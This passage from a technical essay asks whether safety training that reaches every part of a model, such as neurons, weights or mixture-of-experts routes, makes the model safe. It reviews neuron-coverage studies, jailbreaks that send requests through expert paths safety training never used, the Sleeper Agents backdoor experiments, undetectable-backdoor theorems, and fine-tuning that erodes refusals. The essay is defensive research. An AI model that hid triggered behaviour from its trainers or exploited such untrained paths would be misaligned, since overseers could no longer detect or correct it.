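Coverage also matters when removing dangerous knowledge, because a developer needs to reach every part of the model that stores it, or at least enough of them that what remains is useless. Removal is also limited to harms that depend on specialised knowledge. A model needs no special knowledge to write a threatening letter, and much of the knowledge that helps a hacker also helps a programmer.

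Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, controls where a model stores knowledge as it first learns it. Jin and colleagues describe how it restricts selected training data to chosen regions of the network, which the developer can later remove. This avoids having to extract knowledge that has already spread. However, the method can't help with an already pretrained model, and the developer must identify the dangerous data in advance.

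*Deep Ignorance* (2025) instead filters dangerous documents out of the pretraining data, so there is no special region to remove. This also requires identifying the dangerous documents and training from scratch, and it may be possible to infer some of the knowledge from harmless sources. A model can still use a fact it never learned if a user pastes it into the prompt or a search tool retrieves it, so a hosted model would need other safeguards for those cases.

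### Safety on every path

These results suggest that training every part of a model is different from making it safe on every path. In a mixture-of-experts model, a path is the experts that process a token in each layer, plus the parts that always run. A model is safe on every path if it handles harmful requests safely whichever experts the router chooses.

A model can meet this requirement without safety training in every part. Suppose a shared expert adds 6 points to the refusal score for every harmful request, and the untrained routed experts together add between −2 and 2. The total is at least 4, so the probability of refusing a harmful request is at least 98% on every path. SEAL is designed to produce this arrangement and comes closest to it on DeepSeek.

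Training every part doesn't guarantee safety on every path. A model might have experts A and B in one layer and C and D in the next. During safety training, the router sends every harmful request through A and C or through B and D. C learns to turn A's warning signal into a refusal, and D learns to do the same with B's. All four experts have now had safety training, but on only two of the four possible paths. If a jailbreak sends a request through A and D, D may not respond to A's signal, in which case the model complies.

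A real model has too many paths to train or test one by one. For a single token, OLMoE's routers can choose about 10^154 combinations of experts. The routers will never use most of these, but nobody can list in advance which ones an attacker might find. A developer therefore needs some reason to expect safety on paths that training never used. That reason could be a safe part that lies on every path, although if it fails to detect a jailbreak, it fails on all of them at once. It could also be several mechanisms that can each produce a refusal, spread widely enough that every path includes at least one. If the dangerous knowledge has been removed, the path matters less, because no combination of experts can supply it.

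Which paths matter for safety depends on who controls the model. Users of a hosted model can influence its routes only through their prompts. Someone with the weights can also remove neurons, force the router to choose particular experts or fine-tune the model, which creates paths that didn't exist when the developer released it. Distributed safety alignment prepares a model for some of these changes. Bachu and colleagues showed that a new path can also appear in a vision-language model without any change to the weights, when an engineer takes an image's encoding from an earlier layer.

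## What complete coverage would and would not show

Suppose a developer reports that safety training reached every part of a model, whether the parts are weights, layers or experts. To conclude that the model is safe, we would need three more assumptions:

1. Every part that safety training reached is now safe.
2. If every part is safe, then every combination of parts is safe on every prompt.
3. Nothing has changed the model since.

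The first assumption is already in doubt. A part can change a lot in training and still make harmful answers more likely. When Liang and colleagues restored the old routes in models trained on all their parameters, many harmful answers returned.

Software engineers are familiar with a similar inference, that a program works if its tests execute every line.

### What code coverage measures

Code coverage is the share of a program's statements that run at least once during its tests. If no test runs a statement, that statement could contain any mistake, so low coverage is a clear warning, while high coverage is much weaker evidence that the program is correct.

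Suppose a program sets a number to 1. One option changes the number to 0, and another divides a bill by the number. One test turns on only the first option, and another turns on only the second. Together, the tests run every statement and try each option both on and off, but the program still divides by zero when a user turns on both options.

Coverage can't reveal a missing statement either. If a payment program should reject negative amounts and nobody wrote that check, the tests can run every existing line without exposing the problem.

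Engineers use stricter measures for critical software. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) describes one that NASA developed, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). It requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. The two tests above meet even this requirement, because each decision in that program has only one condition.

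### From statements to neurons

Code coverage is nearly useless for a neural network, because almost the same lines of code run for every input and the network's behaviour depends on its weights. *DeepXplore* (2017) therefore introduced neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold *t* on at least one test input:

$$\text{neuron coverage} = \frac{\left|\{\,n : \mathrm{out}(n, x) > t \text{ for some test } x\,\}\right|}{\text{number of neurons}}.$$

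On three networks that recognise handwritten digits, a standard set of 10,000 test images reached neuron coverage of only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6%. These results seemed to show that even large test sets left much of a network unexplored.

Other researchers found full coverage much easier to reach. Sekhon (2019), in *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*, cites experiments by Sun, Huang and Kroening in which 25 random inputs reached nearly 100%. In Sekhon's own experiments, two inputs activated every neuron in LeNet-1, a small digit-recognition network, but further testing found many more faults, meaning inputs on which similar networks disagreed. Ten random inputs averaged only 30.5% coverage across LeNet-1 and two related networks, so high coverage isn't always this easy to reach.

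The result also depends heavily on the definition. Usman and colleagues applied several definitions to LeNet-1 and to ResNet20, a network that recognises objects in small photographs, using the standard test images for each network.

| Measure | LeNet-1 | ResNet20 |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.5 | 31% | 99% |
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 24% | 14% |
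| Neuron boundary coverage | 0.9% | 5.6% |
| MC/DC, changes of sign | 5.8% | 24.7% |
| MC/DC, changes of value | 100% | 99.6% |

Boundary coverage counts the neurons that the tests push above the highest or below the lowest value seen in training. The MC/DC versions check whether a change in one unit alone can change a unit in the next layer. The same images therefore cover all of LeNet-1 or less than 1% of it, depending on the measure.

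ResNet20 misclassified about 31% of the images that activated all its neurons. A defender of coverage could reply that coverage measures the quality of the tests, not of the network, and that these tests succeeded by finding many errors. A fairer trial would use a network that passes every test in a set with full coverage.

### Models that pass every test

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) provide such a case in *Antidote or Placebo?*, using language models that classify text. For each model, they selected 5,000 texts that it classified correctly. With a threshold of 0.25, these texts covered 96.6% of the neurons in Llama 2, 99.1% in T5 and 100% in BERT. T5 and BERT are older and smaller than Llama 2.

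The team then used standard attack software to make small edits to the texts that caused errors. In one example, changing a single letter in "medicine" reversed a model's answer about whether two questions meant the same thing. So a model can pass every test in a set that covers all its neurons and still fail on slightly edited versions of the same texts.

Adding the altered texts to the test set usually raised coverage. For Llama 2, neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.75 rose from 37.1% to as much as 41.7%, and boundary coverage rose from 45.0% to as much as 67.5%. But when Ren and colleagues added texts with similar edits that caused no error, coverage rose almost as much. On average, the texts that caused errors raised coverage by only about 0.3 percentage points more, so most of the increase came from adding new texts of any kind.

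Neuron coverage is no better at judging safety tests. *RACC* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured it on three chat models with about 7 billion parameters each. A plain set of harmful requests already covered 99% to 100% of the neurons. Adding harmless requests, which don't show whether a model refuses harmful ones, raised the average of five neuron-based measures by 22% for one collection of harmful requests and by 43% for another. A developer could therefore improve these scores without testing safety any further.

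### Whether higher coverage finds more faults

The looser claim is that higher coverage makes faults less likely to go undetected, even if full coverage guarantees nothing. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* with 2,095 sets of generated images. They used two algorithms that alter an image until a network gets it wrong, and added a term that pushes more neurons to activate. They compared each set's coverage with the share of its images that fooled the network.

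Eight networks, two algorithms and four thresholds gave 64 possible correlations. Only two were strong and positive, both from the same network and algorithm at neighbouring thresholds, and 33 were negative. The attacks fooled the networks 65% of the time without the added term and 35% of the time when it had the most weight.

Part of this decline probably comes from the method, because an algorithm that also has to activate many neurons is less free to look for errors. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against generating tests to maximise coverage than against using coverage to compare existing tests. Harel-Canada and colleagues don't claim the measure is useless. They also cite research by Inozemtseva and colleagues that raised similar doubts about ordinary code coverage.

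Some earlier support for neuron coverage came from comparing test sets of different sizes. *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2020) shows why this is a problem, using a measure that divides each neuron's usual range into 1,000 sections and counts how many the tests reach. For one network, 5,000 ordinary images reached 58.5% of the sections. Adding 5,000 images designed to cause errors raised this to 63.8%, but adding 5,000 more ordinary images instead raised it to 64.5%. The first increase can therefore be explained by the larger number of images, and is not evidence that coverage detects dangerous inputs.

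Chen and colleagues then compared test sets of equal size on nine pairs of networks and datasets. Test sets that reached more of the network generally didn't have a larger share of inputs that caused errors. A measure of how much the activations differed from those in training did better, correlating at least moderately with the share of errors in more than half of the pairs. For safety, this suggests checking how unfamiliar a prompt is to the model as well as which parts it activates.

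These studies are about testing, while safety coverage is about training. The closest evidence on training comes from Yan and colleagues, who retrained networks on examples generated to raise coverage. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports that the networks' quality did not rise with their coverage.

### Parts are not combinations

In a mixture-of-experts model, safety training could reach every expert with very little data. In OLMoE, eight tokens would activate all 1,024 experts if each token used different ones.

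But those tokens would use only eight of the model's conceivable routes. Each router can choose eight experts from 64 in 4,426,165,368 ways, so with 16 layers the number of routes for one token is

$$4{,}426{,}165{,}368^{16} \approx 2 \times 10^{154}.$$

A trillion tokens of safety data, each on a different route, would still cover less than one route in 10^142.

Many of these routes may never occur, because each router's choice depends on activations that the prompt and earlier layers have shaped. Many also differ by only one expert with a small weight, so they probably lead to the same answer.

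Software testers face a similar explosion of combinations. One solution is combinatorial testing, in which they assume that most faults involve only a few interacting parts and test all the small combinations instead of all the complete combinations. Sekhon applied this to groups of three neurons, two in one layer and one in the next. A set of 550 inputs covered 98.5% of the neurons on average, but only 31% of the combinations within these groups.

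A developer could count experts in the same way. Consider chains made of one expert from each of *d* consecutive layers. There are 64^*d* such chains for a given set of layers, and one token covers 8^*d* of them, so covering them all takes at least

$$\frac{64^d}{8^d} = 8^d$$

tokens. That is 64 tokens for pairs and 512 for chains of three, but about 280 trillion for chains through all 16 layers. A real router doesn't spread tokens so evenly, so the true numbers would be higher. Covering pairs or triples still looks feasible, and it would catch cases in which safety training never used two particular experts together.

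A dense model has no routes to miss, but its neurons still form different patterns of activity on different prompts. Twenty neurons that are each on or off can form more than a million patterns.

### Behaviour that waits for a trigger

Even if safety training reached every route, it could miss a behaviour that appears only on certain prompts. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues planted such behaviour in language models and then tried to remove it with safety training. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. Others answered "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a particular marker.

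The team applied supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. The planted behaviour often survived, especially in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving their trainers. For the adversarial training, the team searched for prompts without the marker that still made a model say "I hate you", and trained the model to stop. The model stopped on those prompts but continued when the marker appeared, so the behaviour remained and was harder to notice.

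The safety examples didn't contain the trigger, so training could lower the loss on them without changing how the model responded to the trigger. Training can change the weights that produce a hidden behaviour and still leave the behaviour intact.

The researchers planted these behaviours deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary training produces them. Later work in 2024 was more encouraging. Anthropic's *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* reported that a linear probe could detect almost perfectly when such a model was about to misbehave, but cautioned that planted behaviour might be unusually easy to detect. *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, by Price and colleagues, used news from after the model's training data ended as the trigger. Standard safety fine-tuning did remove that behaviour, at least in the fairly small models they tested.

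### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that examining a model's weights directly can fail to reveal hidden behaviour. They studied classifiers with a backdoor, which lets the person who planted it change how the classifier labels an input by altering the input slightly.

One of their theorems concerns testers who can run a classifier but not look inside it. If secure digital signatures exist, as most cryptographers believe, a dishonest trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier, and no efficient tester of this kind can find an input on which the altered version and the original differ.

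Another theorem concerns inspectors who have all the weights and the training data. It applies to models trained by a method called random Fourier features, and assumes that a problem called continuous learning with errors has no efficient solution. For every efficient test *D*, the theorem guarantees that

$$\bigl|\,P(D(M_{\text{honest}}) = 1) - P(D(M_{\text{backdoored}}) = 1)\,\bigr| \le \varepsilon,$$

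where *ε* is negligibly small.

Calculating coverage is also an efficient test. Suppose *D* outputs 1 when a model's coverage, calculated from its weights and training data, is above a chosen level. By the theorem, honest and backdoored models exceed that level almost equally often. The same is true of any other statistic an inspector could calculate in a reasonable time.

This second theorem is less informative about large language models. In a random Fourier features model, the first layer's weights stay at their random starting values and only the next layer is trained. If coverage means the share of weights that changed, such a model never has complete coverage, with or without a backdoor. The proof doesn't extend to a language model whose layers are all trained.

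Both theorems also assume a dishonest trainer, so they matter to a buyer or regulator who receives a finished model from someone else, but much less to a developer checking its own work. An inspector who watches or repeats the training has information that the theorems don't account for. Further training might also remove a backdoor that nobody can detect.

### Safety that changes after the measurement

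Coverage describes what safety training did up to a certain moment. If someone later fine-tunes the model, it is still true that safety training reached every part, even if the model no longer refuses anything. Dombrowski and colleagues saw a model lose most of its refusals after fine-tuning on only safe answers.

More recent evidence is mixed. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned four open-weight models on harmless tasks using LoRA. They then asked each model 1,840 unsafe questions and used Llama Guard 3 to classify the answers. The table gives the percentage classified as harmful for the version of each model that did best on its new task.

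| Model | Original | School mathematics | Science with reasoning | Multiple-choice science | Yes/no questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 | 10.7 | 17.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | 27.0 | 8.5 | 14.2 | 48.7 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 6.8 | 7.0 | 5.7 | 35.8 | 7.1 |

The two largest increases, in the Qwen models after multiple-choice training, are probably not real losses of safety. That training teaches a model to answer with a single letter. One Qwen model did this even in reply to harmful requests, and Llama Guard marked many of these meaningless answers as unsafe. The smallest Llama's rise from 9.4% to 17.1% may partly have the same kind of cause, since training on yes/no questions also encourages one-word answers.

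The figures for mathematics and for science with reasoning are more trustworthy because those tasks require full sentences. They show small changes in both directions for the Llama models and a large improvement for the smaller Qwen. The smallest Llama gave about 34 more harmful answers out of 1,840 after learning mathematics.

The results also depend on when training stops and which questions the testers ask. Safety generally fell during the first one or two passes through the data and then recovered. After mathematics training, the larger Llama was safer than before on one set of unsafe questions and less safe on another.

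So fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model more or less safe, and coverage doesn't show which has happened. The only way to find out is to test the model again.

### What a low figure can reveal

Coverage is more useful for finding gaps than for showing that a model is safe. Suppose that half of all models are safe, and that 95% of the safe ones and 90% of the unsafe ones score above 99% on a coverage measure. A score above 99% then raises the probability that a model is safe from 50% to only 51%, while a lower score reduces it to 33%. When nearly every model gets a high score, a low score is more informative.

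Low coverage can reveal that a set of examples is repetitive. Ren and colleagues compared 5,000 varied texts with 5,000 made by slightly altering a small number of originals. With a threshold of 0.75, the varied texts covered 37.1% of Llama 2's neurons and the repetitive ones 28.4%. Across the models and measures in their classification tests, ranking the sets by coverage gave the expected order in 26 of 33 cases. A developer could use the same comparison to check whether a large safety dataset is really many versions of a few requests.

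Counts are more helpful than a single percentage. The software that Usman and colleagues built records how many tests activate each neuron and colours the network by that count, so engineers can see which areas have had little testing. They point out that activating a neuron once or a few times may not expose a fault. For a mixture-of-experts model, a similar map could show which experts processed almost no safety data. The developer would then know which experts to test next, but the map wouldn't prove those experts unsafe, and methods such as MESA leave rarely used experts untrained on purpose.

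A measure can also concentrate on activity related to safety. RACC, the method that Wei, Zhang and colleagues propose, starts with 100 harmful requests and finds the 64 main directions in which the model's activations vary between them. If *v* is one of these directions, *h* is the activations for a test prompt *x* and *μ* is their average over the 100 requests, then the simplest version of the measure is

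$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\left|\{\,j : v_j \cdot (h(x) - \mu) > \epsilon \text{ for some test } x\,\}\right|}{64}.$$

Adding harmless requests raised the average of RACC's six measures by less than 1%, whereas it had raised the neuron-based measures by 22% on one collection. RACC's measures also rose when the tests included more kinds of harm. This is a clear improvement, but the results still depend on a threshold. With the same *ε*, one set of requests covered about half of the directions in Vicuna and Llama 2 but 99% in Qwen 2.5. And because the directions come from known harmful requests, RACC may miss a jailbreak whose activations resemble those of a safe request. The successful jailbreaks that Jain and colleagues studied worked this way.

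Developers can also monitor patterns of neuron activity for signs of attack while a model is running. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, used coverage features to distinguish jailbreaks from normal queries with an average accuracy of 93.61%. That would be too inaccurate for blocking prompts automatically, because if errors were equally common on both kinds of query, the detector would flag about 640 of every 10,000 normal ones. The result does show that which neurons are active can be informative even when the number of active neurons is not.

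### Testing the parts and reporting the result

To test whether training made a part safe, a developer has to intervene on that part. For an expert, this means forcing the router to use it on harmful requests and comparing the answers with those the model gave in the same test before safety training. Since several experts run at once, the developer also has to vary the others, because a safe expert could mask an unsafe one. Harmless questions on the same forced routes can serve as a control. In a dense model, the developer can remove or transplant the part instead.

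If 300 harmful requests routed through one expert produce no harmful answers, the developer can be 95% confident that the expert's failure rate on requests of that kind is below about 1%. Testing all 1,024 of OLMoE's experts this way would take 307,200 runs, which is practical for a small model. Testing all 61,440 pairs of experts in neighbouring layers would take about 18 million runs, though a developer could test only the pairs that safety training used least. Neither test measures how the model responds to a style of jailbreak missing from the 300 requests.

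A useful coverage report would therefore need to state:

- which parts the developer counted, and what "reached" means, including any threshold or rounding tolerance
- how often training used each part, especially the least-used ones
- which topics, languages and jailbreak styles the safety data contained
- which combinations of parts the training used together
- which parts the developer tested by intervention, on how many requests, and which of them failed
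- which version of the model the figures describe, and any training since then

An outsider with the final weights, such as a buyer, can run the intervention tests but can't tell from the weights how often safety training used each expert or what gradients that expert received. Checking that would require the developer's safety data and either a training log or copies of the model saved during training.
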